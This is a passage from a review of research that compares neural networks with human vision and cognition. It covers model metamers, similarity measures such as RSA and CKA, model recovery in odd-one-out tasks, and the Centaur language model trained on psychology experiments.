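One alternative that Bowers and colleagues offered is JIM, a network that John Hummel and Irving Biederman built in 1992 to recognise simple line drawings by their parts and the relations between them. JIM explains why people are sensitive to how an object's parts fit together, which current networks don't. But it can't take a photograph as input, so it can't be tested on Brain-Score. Many of the commentators think this disqualifies it. *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis* (Golan, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) argues that, other things being equal, a model of one phenomenon is worse than a model that predicts responses to any image. The more general model is also easier to refute, since anyone can look for an image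 on which it fails.

Golan and colleagues also argue that a list of failures could not refute neural networks in general. A network can in principle implement any computation, so they regard networks as a language for stating hypotheses about vision. Refuting one hypothesis may suggest a better one. The discovery of texture bias, for example, led to training methods that reduce it.

Bowers and colleagues replied that they had never proposed giving up on networks and had listed further work on them first among four approaches worth pursuing. They also pointed out that researchers found texture bias through a controlled experiment, and that Golan and colleagues hadn't named any insight that came from an uncontrolled one.

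The idea of networks as a language is hard to reconcile with another claim in the same commentary, that networks are the "current best" models of human vision. Only a particular network, not a language, can be the best model of something, and each network needs its own evidence. Even if a network is the best model available, that is a reason to keep working on it and a much weaker reason to believe that it shares a mechanism with people, since all the available models may be poor.

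Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) agreed that some claims for networks were exaggerated, but thought the critics too pessimistic about a technology whose limitations often disappear within a few years. They wanted models that both predict and explain, because "an explanation without prediction cannot be trusted". Bowers and colleagues answered that controlled experiments test predictions too. When a model succeeds in these experiments, unlike in other tests of prediction, the researcher learns something about why.

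Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love went beyond correlation by replacing the activity in one layer of a network with human brain activity, converted by a linear fit, and then running the rest of the network. It still recognised objects more often than chance, which they took as evidence that the representations are similar. But Bowers and colleagues noted that accuracy fell from about 80 percent to under 10 in one experiment, and from about 58 percent to under 2 in another. They added that the linear fit might be turning the brain's information about shape into the network's information about texture, in which case even this test would not rule out a confound.

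### Pictures that only the network recognises

A different kind of test identifies which differences between images a network ignores. Any system that recognises cats has to ignore some differences, such as changes in lighting or in the angle of the cat's head. Researchers call these invariances. A network could label every ordinary photograph correctly and still have quite different invariances from people.

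Vision scientists have long studied invariances with metamers, which are physically different stimuli that look identical. A mixture of red and green light can look the same as pure yellow light, because both have the same effect on the three types of colour sensor in the eye. Nothing later in the brain can recover the difference. Likewise, if one stage of a network only adds the brightness of two pixels, values of 3 and 5 give the same result as 8 and 0, and no later stage can tell them apart.

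Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks. They put a photograph through a network and recorded the activity at one stage. Then they started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels, leaving the network unchanged, until the image produced almost the same activity at that stage. The later stages then matched as well, so the network gave the new image the same label as the photograph. They kept a metamer only if the labels matched and the activity was far closer than for two randomly chosen images.

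Next they asked people to sort the metamers into sixteen categories, such as "dog" or "chair". This test is easier to pass than the traditional one, which requires two stimuli to look identical. A person might notice many differences between a photograph and its metamer that don't matter for recognising the object, and a network that only recognises objects need not register them. But if the network ignores only what people ignore when they recognise a dog, people should still recognise the dog in the metamer.

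People could mostly recognize metamers from the early stages, which discard little, so the metamer looked much like the photograph. Recognition fell at later stages and was close to chance (about 6 percent with sixteen categories) by the last ones. Many of these images looked like noise. People's wrong answers had no reliable pattern, so the images weren't reminding them of some other object.

This happened with all ten of the standard visual networks, five trained on ImageNet and five on larger datasets. At the time of the experiment, the five ImageNet networks ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th at predicting brain data on Brain-Score. It also happened with two networks trained to recognise spoken words. People listened to two-second clips and picked the word in the middle from a list of 793. They did much worse on metamers from late stages, many of which sounded like noise.

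Across 26 visual networks, a stage's accuracy in predicting brain activity was a poor guide to whether people could recognise its metamers. There were modest correlations for V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, but neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Measurement noise doesn't explain the weak relationship, because the inferior temporal cortex measurements were reliable enough to allow a correlation of up to 0.92. For the auditory networks, the correlation over the whole auditory cortex was −0.06.

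### Which changes made metamers easier to recognise

Feather and colleagues tried several changes that one might expect to help.

| Change to the network | Effect on people's recognition of its metamers |
|---|---|
| Learning without labels | Some gains at middle stages, still near chance at the end |
| Training on repainted photographs, to reduce texture bias | None |
| Adding random changes to the training images | Much less benefit than adversarial training |
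| Adversarial training | Clearly better, though late stages still fell short |
| Filtering out fine detail before each reduction in resolution | Much better at middle stages, little change at the end |

Adversarial training means altering the training images slightly, in whatever way most misleads the network, and teaching it to give the right label anyway. It helped in every visual network tested and in most of the auditory ones. For sounds, altering the simulated output of the inner ear helped more than altering the sound wave.

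Training on repainted photographs failed here, even though the same kind of training had made ResNet-50 usually choose shape over texture, as people do. So a network can learn to choose as people do between a cat's outline and an elephant's skin, and still treat an image that looks like noise to people as a clear image of a cat.

Other networks generally couldn't recognise the metamers either. Across 219 stages of visual networks, people and other networks tended to succeed and fail on metamers from the same stages. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has invariances of its own, which the task doesn't require and other networks don't share. Yet when measured by error consistency, networks agreed with one another much more than with people. Those tests used pictures made from ordinary objects and textures, and networks resembled each other much less on metamers, which are designed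 around one network's quirks.

People might have private quirks too, and metamers made for one person's visual system might be unrecognisable to everyone else. Nobody can make such metamers at present, because that would require access to all the relevant activity in the person's brain. Feather and colleagues argue that recognition can happen without such quirks, because some changes to a network greatly reduce them. That is a good reason to think people could lack them, but not direct evidence that they do.

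A defender of networks could also say that the images are unfair, since no network or person sees them outside a laboratory. That may be a good answer for an engineer who only wants correct labels on ordinary photographs. It works less well for someone who offers the network as a model of human vision, because they are making a claim about which information the visual system keeps, and these images test that claim directly.

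Passing the test would prove much less than failing it. A network that only copied its input to its output would pass, because its metamers would be identical to the original photographs and people would recognise all of them, but it couldn't recognise anything. Passing is necessary but not sufficient for having the same invariances as people, because the test checks only whether people ignore the differences that the model discards, and people may ignore others too. If a stage fails, its features may still exist in the brain, but they can't be all that people use to recognise the object.

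### Later work on metamers

If the problem comes from the quirks of individual networks, matching several at once should remove much of it. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried this by adjusting an image for ten steps to suit one network, ten to suit the next, and so on for 40,000 steps. Metamers from a group of four convolutional networks were recognisable even when they came from a stage 80 percent of the way through the networks, while those from a single convolutional network were not.

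Groups of vision transformers did not show the same benefit. Their late metamers were neither recognisable nor natural-looking. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that still scored low on recognisability. Lukas and colleagues judged the images using other networks and standard measures of image quality. This is a reasonable substitute for human judges, given how closely people and networks agreed in the earlier study, but the experiment would be worth repeating with people.

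Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, began by measuring human perception. Their program altered a photograph in a direction taken from an early, middle or late stage of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. A participant saw the original and the altered version for a fifth of a second each, then saw one of them again and reported which it was. The program adjusted the size of the alteration based on the answers until the participant could only just tell the two apart.

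People were less sensitive to alterations based on early stages than to those based on late ones, and Kamao and colleagues concluded that the network matches human vision worse at the early stages. This is compatible with what Feather and colleagues found, although the two results look like opposites. Because early stages discard very little, people recognise their metamers easily, but these stages may also register many small differences that people miss, as the network that only copies its input does. Kamao and colleagues' result comes from one network and one kind of feature (statistics that ignore where in the picture things are), so it may not hold more widely.

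### When function and representation come apart

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved in *Not all solutions are created equal* that two networks of a simple kind can have matching representations without computing the same thing, and vice versa. Researchers often treat such a match as a sign that two systems do compute the same thing.

The network has two layers and no non-linear functions. It multiplies an input *x* by a table of weights *W*₁ to get a hidden representation *h*, then multiplies *h* by a second table *W*₂ to get the output. Now take any invertible table *Q*, replace *W*₁ with *QW*₁, and replace *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹. The output is

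*W*₂*Q*⁻¹*QW*₁*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*

which is what it was before. But the hidden representation has changed from *h* to *Qh*, and the similarity matrix generally changes with it. Braun and colleagues worked out every set of weights that solves a given task. In one example, a network had to place items in a hierarchy of categories, and they found a solution in which the hidden representations of the items form the outline of an elephant. The network still gives all the right answers, though an RSA of its hidden layer would reveal nothing about the hierarchy. The reverse is easier to see. Keep *W*₁ and change *W*₂, and the network gives different answers from exactly the same representation.

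They then asked what would force the representation to reflect the task, and the answer was tolerance of noise in the weights. Good performance on new inputs and tolerance of noise in the input were not enough.

To see why, suppose a network has one hidden unit and only has to copy its input. Its two weights must multiply to 1, so they could be 1 and 1, or 4 and ¼. If the input is 1 and each weight varies slightly at random, the variance of the output is roughly proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 for the first pair and about 16 for the second. A network whose output must stay accurate despite such noise has to keep its weights balanced, which rules out most of the strange solutions.

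Simulations with non-linear networks supported these conclusions. If brains also have to tolerate small random changes in their connections, as seems likely, they may be less free to vary than the elephant example suggests. A match between a network and a brain would then be less surprising, and might reflect a shared need to tolerate such changes as well as a shared task.

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) examines a different gap, between what information can be read out of a group of units (decoding) and how that information is divided among the units (encoding). Suppose one network has a unit for cats and a unit for dogs, so a cat gives (1, 0) and a dog gives (0, 1). In another network, both units respond to both animals, with a cat giving (0.71, 0.71) and a dog (−0.71, 0.71). The second set of responses is a rotation of the first,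 so the distance between cat and dog is 1.41 in both networks. RSA compares these distances, so it can't distinguish the two networks.

To test this, the researchers trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. In half of them, an extra training goal pushed the units to specialise in particular digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5 percent.

| Measure, relative to ordinary networks | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialised units |
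|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity in how the units are organised | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

For the third row, Bertram and colleagues mapped each network's units, placing those that respond to the same images close together, and compared the shapes of the maps. The specialised networks also used more separate pathways for different digits. The difference on blurred digits is small, but it shows that two networks with nearly identical RSA and CKA scores can behave differently on unfamiliar images.

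They found something similar in recordings from the retina and visual cortex of mice. A well-chosen 5 percent of the neurons brought all the measures close to their maximum. For RSA and CKA, even a random sample was enough. Scores also stayed high whether the sample covered the whole map of neurons or only a few neighbourhoods. So a model could score highly against a brain area by resembling a small, unrepresentative part of it.

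Bertram and colleagues don't think this invalidates RSA or CKA, which still measure how well one can read information out of a population. They also don't claim that their own map identifies the circuits that produce a network's answers. How individual neurons contribute matters a great deal to anyone who wants to claim a shared mechanism, but it may not matter to someone who only wants to know what information a brain area contains.

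### Holding a model to the standard of another animal

Comparing networks with brains is difficult partly because researchers have not agreed on how flexibly a model may be fitted to brain data. A flexible fit can make unlike systems match, but if each unit had to match exactly one neuron, the standard would be so strict that even two healthy brains would fail it, since the number of neurons in the cortex can differ by a factor of two between people.

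Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose using comparisons between animals to set the rules for comparing a model with a brain. The researcher first finds the strictest set of conversions that can still predict one animal's activity accurately from another's, and then uses only those conversions for the model. The conversion must work in both directions, as it would between two animals. A model therefore scores lower if some of its activity has no counterpart in the brain, whereas ordinary linear prediction ignores such activity.

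Thobani and colleagues tried the idea on copies of a single network that had started training from different random weights. A linear fit converted one copy's activity into another's only moderately well, even at the same layer, because each unit applies a non-linear function to its summed input. Before that function, the copies were very nearly linear conversions of each other. The researchers therefore undid the function, applied a linear fit, and then applied the function again. This predicted activity better than a plain linear fit and distinguished layers more accurately. A much more flexible conversion predicted activity about as well but didn't distinguish layers as clearly, while a strict matching of individual units did worse at both.

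In recordings from mice and people, too, they report that a conversion can predict accurately and still separate one brain area from another. This is a good answer to the complaint that linear fits are too flexible. It doesn't answer Bowers and colleagues' complaint about the photographs, though. If the pictures never separate texture from shape, a network that relies on texture might still pass for a typical animal. (A further check is model recovery, which tests whether a scoring method can pick out the right model when researchers already know which one produced the data.)

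### Language models and shared meaning

Similar questions arise for language. Bowers and colleagues discuss a 2021 study reporting that language models could predict nearly 100 percent of the explainable variation (the part that isn't noise) in brain responses to written sentences. In three of the study's four datasets, the explainable part was only 4 to 10 percent of the total variation. The models also predicted activity outside the brain's language areas, in some analyses better than inside them, so their success may have had little to do with language specifically.

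Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, looked more closely at what explains a good prediction. They used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that active neurons produce, to record the brain activity of one person telling eight stories in Mandarin and then of 22 people listening to recordings of them. When people follow a story, some of their brain activity comes to track the storyteller's, and Hong and colleagues wanted to know which aspects of meaning account for this.

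Twenty other people rated 766 words from the stories on ten dimensions, including space, time, emotion and animacy (how alive a thing is). Five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated the same words. Both sets of ratings helped explain how listeners' brain activity tracked the storyteller's, beyond what the sounds of the words explained. Overall, the two sets predicted this tracking about equally well.

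But the overall prediction score did not show that the ratings were organised differently. The models differed most from people on animacy, emotion and socialness, which is how much a word has to do with other people. Larger models came closer to the human pattern but did not fully match it. Hong and colleagues suggest that these dimensions depend on social and emotional experience, which a model gets only second-hand from text.

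The study used the models' ratings, not their internal activity, so their internal representations may not differ from people's in the same way. A model might represent how emotional a word is in much the same way people do, but use the rating scale differently. All five models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the larger ones' ratings were closer to people's, so the gap may have narrowed.

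## Twenty vision models fitted to human similarity judgements

Model recovery tests whether a scoring method can identify the model that generated a set of data. It is hard to do with brain recordings, because the simulated recordings would need realistic noise, but much easier with choices among three pictures. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) ran this test on twenty vision networks and found that the network that generated the data often did not score highest.

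### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. The answer is obvious for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but people may well disagree about a knife, a table and a candelabra. The task avoids a problem with rating scales, where one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5.

The largest set of such choices uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) describes 4.70 million choices by 12,340 people. These cover less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion triplets possible with one picture per object, so researchers have to estimate most of the human similarity matrix with a model.

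People gave the most common answer to a triplet about 68 percent of the time, which sets the noise ceiling. Guessing would score 33 percent. When the same person saw a triplet again after 16 to 20 others, they gave the same answer 86 percent of the time. Some participants may have remembered their first answer, but the gap suggests that much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people, which a model can't capture if it gives everyone the same answer.

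### From similarities to choices

To predict these choices, researchers assume that people look for the most similar pair and reject the remaining picture. They first turn the similarity of each pair, *S*, into a positive number, *q* = exp(*S*/*T*). The probability that someone rejects picture a is the share of the total that belongs to the other two pictures:

*P*(a) = *q*(b,c) / [*q*(a,b) + *q*(a,c) + *q*(b,c)]

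The temperature, *T*, controls how closely the choices follow the similarities. Suppose the similarity is 2 for a cat and a dog, 1 for the dog and a car, and 0 for the cat and the car. At a temperature of 1, the three values of *q* are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The odd one out is then the car with probability 0.67, the cat with probability 0.24 and the dog with probability 0.09. The car's probability is 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.51 at a temperature of 2.

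The formula gives each pair of pictures a single similarity, whatever the third picture is. The psychologist Amos Tversky objected to this kind of theory in 1977. According to *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026), he had evidence that human similarity judgements depend on context and are asymmetric, meaning A can seem more like B than B seems like A. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can still predict judgements very well if the weight of each dimension changes with the context. The networks below use the same dimension weights for every triplet, so some of their errors may come from the formula rather than their representations.

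### Fixed and flexible scoring

A network's similarity for two pictures is the dot product of their vectors. Fixed scoring uses these similarities as they are, while flexible scoring first applies a linear transformation to the vectors, fitted to human choices. A full transformation has one weight for each pair of old and new units, so a network with 2,048 units needs about 4.2 million weights, almost as many as there are human choices.

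*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods ("zero-shot" and "linear probing"). With zero-shot scoring, a network's ImageNet accuracy was barely correlated with its agreement with people (0.10). Training data and the training objective affected agreement much more than size or architecture did. A linear fit to THINGS choices also improved agreement with two other sets of human similarity judgements, so it generalised beyond the triplets it was fitted to.

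Avitan and Golan scored their twenty networks both ways, using only pictures they had left out of the fitting. They also tried two intermediate methods, one that only reweights each unit and one that combines all the units into 30 numbers.

| Share of human choices predicted | Fixed | Reweighting only | Mixing down to 30 numbers | Full fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 47.8% | 55.8% | 59.4% | 59.6% |
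| ViT-L/16 | 53.7% | 55.6% | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| SimCLR | 38.8% | 51.0% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 36.9% | 39.9% | 51.2% | 50.7% |
| Average of all 20 | 43.2% | 49.4% | 55.7% | 55.5% |

The full fit improved every network's score and cut the gap between the best and the worst from about 17 points to 9. SimCLR, which learned without labels, rose from 17th place to 5th. CLIP ResNet-50, which had learned to match images with text, ended up almost level with ViT-L/16, which had learned to label photographs. No network was significantly better than all the others. A flexible method is the better choice if only prediction matters, but on average the full fit predicted no better than mixing down to 30 numbers.

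### An experiment with a known answer

To find out whether the winner of such a comparison is the right model, Avitan and Golan carried out model recovery in five steps:

1. They fitted each network to about 4.5 million human choices, using the full linear fit.
2. They adjusted each network's temperature so that its choices would vary as much as people's do. In a separate experiment, about 30 people had judged each of 1,000 triplets, and a person's answer matched the majority of the others 67.8 percent of the time. Each network's favourite answer therefore had to have an average probability of 67.8 percent on the same triplets.
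3. They chose one network as the source and generated its answers to new triplets at random, according to its probabilities.
4. They refitted all twenty networks, including the source, to these simulated answers. Every network started again from its original representation.
5. They tested the networks on simulated answers about pictures that had played no part in the refitting. Recovery succeeded if the source had the highest accuracy.

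The simulations used 18 dataset sizes, from 50 triplets to 4.2 million. At each size, each of the 20 networks was the source for 30 random samples of triplets, making 600 simulations. Picking a network at random would identify the source 5 percent of the time.

With a few thousand triplets, the source model fitted best less than 20 percent of the time. With 100,000, a typical size for a small experiment, it still did so less than half the time. Recovery levelled off below 80 percent, even with 4.2 million triplets. When Avitan and Golan added ten more networks, it levelled off near 70 percent.

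Identifying broader properties of the source was not much easier. In the larger group of networks, the winner had the same kind of training objective (labels, images alone, or images with text) as the source only 73.7 percent of the time. It was the same type of network, convolutional or transformer, 70.3 percent of the time, though a guess between two types would often be right.

The mistakes also favoured particular networks. CLIP ResNet-50 repeatedly came first on data that other networks had generated, and it also came first on the real human choices. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it came first in all 30 simulations where it generated the data and in 60 of the other 570. It would then be the true source in only a third of those 90 cases, even if recovery across all the networks was close to 80 percent. Its first place on the human data is therefore weaker evidence than the overall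 recovery rate suggests.

### Why a network can lose on its own data

A network can be worse than a rival at predicting its own choices because it makes those choices using weights learned from millions of human judgements, then has to relearn the weights from noisy simulated answers. The fitting method also penalises large departures from the network's original similarities. Every network that generated data had already been fitted to people, so all the simulated data were somewhat human-like, which probably helped any rival that was close to human judgements from the start.

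Avitan and Golan's analysis supports this explanation. They measured how far the linear fit had moved each network's similarity matrix, on a scale where 0 means no change. The shift was 0.17 for CLIP ResNet-50 and 0.62 for Inception-ResNet-v2, one of the networks that often lost on their own data. Networks whose matrices moved more were generally harder to recover and worse at predicting other networks' choices.

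The other cause they identify is effective dimensionality, which estimates how many independent directions account for most of the variation in a representation. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along each direction,

effective dimensionality = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Effective dimensionality is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. Two directions with variances of 5 and 5 give 100/50 = 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because the second direction adds little variation. After fitting, CLIP ResNet-50 had an effective dimensionality of 16, and EfficientNet B7, which was often not recovered, had 218. Across all the networks, higher effective dimensionality was associated with poorer recovery, probably because a representation that varies in many directions takes more data to learn again.

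The evidence for the shift is stronger than the evidence for dimensionality. Dimensionality no longer had a significant effect when Avitan and Golan measured it differently, but the shift still did. Both results are correlations across only twenty networks. The number of weights doesn't seem to be the main problem, because giving every network's linear fit the same 500 inputs did not improve recovery.

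### Predicting well and identifying the right model

Avitan and Golan repeated the simulations with less flexible scoring, using the same method to generate the data and to refit the networks. As the scoring became less flexible, the networks predicted human choices less accurately, but it became easier to tell which network had generated the data.

The choice between fixed and flexible scoring still depends on the purpose. Fixed scoring would mark down the toy network that grouped the cat with the car because of their shared background, which is fair when studying how the network organises pictures by itself, but not when studying what information it contains. Flexible scoring works well for predicting people's choices. It is less suited to finding which network is most like people, because a high score may owe more to the fit than to the network's own representation.

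An earlier test also gives some support to stricter scoring. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) used the activity of known networks in place of brain recordings and found that success in identifying the networks varied a lot and depended on the pictures. According to Avitan and Golan, CKA, which involves no fitting, ranked the true network first whenever it was among the candidates, while linear prediction identified most but not all of the networks. But the data contained no noise, and when the true network was missing, CKA had trouble telling convolutional networks from transformers.

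That last result matters because the human visual system is never among the candidates. Avitan and Golan therefore regard recovery as a necessary check but not a sufficient one. Their exact percentages apply only to this task and this set of networks, and they don't claim that the problem is equally severe for brain recordings. (There, too, a single score can hide differences. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) found that models with nearly identical accuracy can predict different aspects of the brain's response.)

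Some comparisons do pass model recovery. In *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026), the researchers simulated data from each of several rival accounts of how people learn sequences, and could generally tell which account had produced them. The parameters of those accounts could be fitted to one participant at a time, which is very different from fitting millions of weights to the pooled choices of thousands of people.

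Avitan and Golan suggest changing the scoring method, the networks or the pictures. Changing the pictures seems the most promising, because random triplets are often uninformative. Nearly any network that recognises objects will pick the candelabra as the odd one out when the other two pictures show a cat and a dog. Triplets on which the networks disagree would distinguish between them better, and fewer triplets might be enough.

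### The properties behind the choices

Even if the comparison picked the right network, its score wouldn't show why that network makes the same choices as people. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) looked for the reasons by treating a network as a participant in the odd-one-out task. They used fixed scoring to generate choices for 20 million triplets from VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet.

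They then analysed the human choices and the network's choices separately but in the same way. For each set, a program gave every object a list of numbers, called dimensions, that predicted the choices as well as possible. None of the numbers could be negative, and most had to be close to zero. The dimensions therefore couldn't cancel each other out, and many corresponded to a recognisable property, such as being food or round. The program needed 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

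A person and a network can make the same choice for different reasons. Suppose a person's "animal" dimension is 2 for a cat, 1 for a dog and 0 for a candelabra, and a network has the same three values on a "furry texture" dimension. For both, the similarity of the cat and the dog is 2 × 1 = 2 and the other two similarities are 0, so both reject the candelabra with probability 0.79. If the pictures showed a hairless cat, a dog and a fur coat, the person would probably reject the coat and the network would reject the cat.

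Two lab members sorted the dimensions into semantic (what a thing is), visual (how it looks), mixed and unclear, without knowing which ones came from people. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while the network relied more on visual and mixed ones. Four other networks also had a larger share of visual and mixed dimensions than people did. The visual bias was smaller but still present in the network CLIP, even though it had learned from written descriptions of images.

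The two similarity matrices had a correlation of 0.55. The best-matched pairs of dimensions reached 0.80, but even these could differ in meaning. The animal dimension from the human data was high for animals in general. Its closest counterpart in the network was very low for some animals and high for some cages and pieces of mesh, perhaps because cages and animals often appear in the same photographs.

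Mahner and colleagues tested which dimensions affected the choices by removing one dimension at a time and recalculating the choice probabilities for 10 million triplets. People's choices depended most on semantic dimensions, while the network's depended most on visual and mixed ones. In a sizeable fraction of triplets, people and the network made the same choice but relied on different dimensions.

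Studying the network alone would not have revealed this. When the researchers changed the colour, shape or background of a picture, the network's dimensions largely responded as expected from their labels, so the label "animal" looked right until the researchers compared that dimension with the human one.

The experiment may exaggerate the difference between people and networks in ordinary recognition. People were judging similarity, which encourages them to think about what the objects are, whereas VGG-16 had learned only to label photographs. Mahner and colleagues accept that people, too, might rely mainly on visual properties when recognising objects. The network's visual bias also depends partly on how its dimensions are weighted, and a linear fit could have given the semantic ones more weight.

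A larger study suggests that dimensions shared by many networks are more human-like than those peculiar to one. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, extracted 50 dimensions from each of 162 networks and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other networks. Online participants, shown the highest-scoring pictures for a sample of the dimensions, judged 78 percent of the least shared dimensions to be uninterpretable, but only 4 percent of the most shared. Of the most shared dimensions, 80 percent were semantic or mixed.

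The researchers split each network's dimensions into a more shared half and a less shared half, and used each half to predict human odd-one-out choices without fitting weights. The more shared half was right 42 percent of the time and the less shared half 37 percent. The difference was reliable, but both figures are closer to the 33 percent expected from guessing than to the noise ceiling of about 68 percent. The less shared dimensions contributed about as much to each network's similarity matrix as the more shared ones, so a network can contain human-like dimensions and still rely heavily on others that mean little to people.

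Differences in architecture, training data, size and accuracy did not explain why some networks had more of the shared dimensions. Further training on human similarity judgements, as in a method called AligNet, increased sharing in eight of the nine networks tested and improved their predictions of human choices.

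## Centaur, a language model trained on psychology experiments

Centaur extends training on human judgements from vision to much more of psychology. It is a language model trained on more than ten million choices people made in experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. In the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist who was not involved in the research, says that it does many types of task "in a way that's just like a human subject".

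People might conclude that Centaur usefully predicts human choices, that it can stand in for human participants, or that it explains how people think. Each conclusion needs different evidence, and the case for the first is by far the strongest.

### Experiments as text

Centaur's training data, called Psych-101, cover 160 experiments, 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. Binz and colleagues picked experiments that had public data for every trial and that they could put into words without losing much. They wrote out each participant's session as one document, with the instructions first and then what the person saw, chose and received on each trial. In one example, the participant chooses between slot machines B and C, first pressing C and getting −8 points, then pressing B and getting 0. Psych-101 also includes the odd-one-out task, with words such as "tablet", "fox" and "vent" instead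 of pictures.

The researchers started from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model already trained on a vast amount of text. They left its weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15 percent of the original total. They then fine-tuned the model, which means they trained it further on new data. They scored it only on the words that recorded a human choice, so it learned to predict people's choices rather than the text of the instructions.

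This training rewarded the very likeness that the tests would later measure, which is the gaming problem in a very direct form.

### Predicting the next choice

On each trial, Centaur reads the session so far, including the person's real earlier choices, and gives a probability to each possible next choice. Its score for the trial is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the choice the person made. A probability of 0.8 scores 0.22, 0.5 scores 0.69 and 0.1 scores 2.30, so lower scores are better.

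Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 percent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They compared it with the original Llama and with 14 models that psychologists and statisticians had built for particular kinds of task, such as choosing between gambles or learning from rewards. They also tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101.

| Average score (lower is better) | Centaur | Llama | Existing model |
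|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 0.64 to what the person did, compared with 0.57 for the existing models. Centaur beat them in all but one of the experiments where a comparison was possible, and no earlier model had predicted choices across such a range of tasks.

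The comparison was somewhat unfair to the existing models, because each had to use the same parameters for every participant. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that psychologists usually fit such models to one person at a time. Suppose half the participants like risk and half avoid it. A gambling model with the same parameters for everyone has to predict something in between, while Centaur can adjust its predictions to each person based on their first twenty choices. Some of Centaur's lead may come from this ability to adjust to individuals.

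The "new story" in the second row belongs to the two-step task, which psychologists use to study planning. A participant picks one of two spaceships. Each usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other one 30 percent of the time. On arrival, the participant picks one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure, and the aliens' generosity changes slowly over the session. People who don't plan tend to repeat whatever led to treasure, while someone who plans will switch ships if the treasure came after an unusual flight, because the other ship usually flies to the generous alien's planet. Psych-101 included the spaceship version, and Centaur still did well when magic carpets replaced the spaceships.

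The third row makes Centaur look slightly better than it is, because the existing model's parameters came from a task with only two options. That model did hardly better than guessing among three options, which would score 1.10. The logical reasoning questions came from a law school admission test that normally offers five answers. If the experiment kept that format, guessing would score 1.61, so Centaur's 1.65 would be slightly worse than guessing, though still better than Llama's score.

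A retest in August 2026 shows more clearly how far this kind of training carries over to new experiments. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101. On new participants in familiar experiments, model size hardly mattered, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match a rebuilt version of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur if it had enough added weights.

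They then tested the models on eighteen experiments from Psych-201, a larger successor to Psych-101. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduced Psych-201, which contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants. Eight models that had all scored between 0.509 and 0.537 on familiar experiments now scored between 0.788 and 1.033. Only three of the fourteen models beat an ordinary language model that had not been trained on Psych-101, whereas all fourteen had beaten it on the familiar experiments. Oh and Gobet suggest using such models to estimate an experiment's noise ceiling. They think the estimate is trustworthy for the kinds of experiment in Psych-101 but untested for other kinds.

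### Brain recordings and another retest

Binz and colleagues also report that fine-tuning brought Centaur's internal activity closer to that of the human brain, although it was not trained on brain data. They used fMRI recordings of 94 people who each made 300 choices in the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they fitted a linear regression to predict the recorded activity from each model's internal activations, then tested it on a separate part of the session. Centaur's activations predicted the brain activity better than Llama's at every layer.

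A second test used recordings of five people reading 1,000 short sentences. Centaur's correlation was on average only 0.007 higher than Llama's. The difference was barely statistically significant when the researchers pooled the layers (*P* = 0.045) and was not significant for any single layer. They mainly wanted to check that fine-tuning did no harm on an unrelated task, and it seems to have done none.

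The two-step result is harder to interpret because winning treasure both changes a participant's brain activity and appears in the text that Centaur reads. A model that keeps better track of wins and losses should predict the brain recordings better, even if it tracks them in a way no brain does. Photographs of cats pose the same problem, because shape and fur appear together and a model can use either to recognize the cat.

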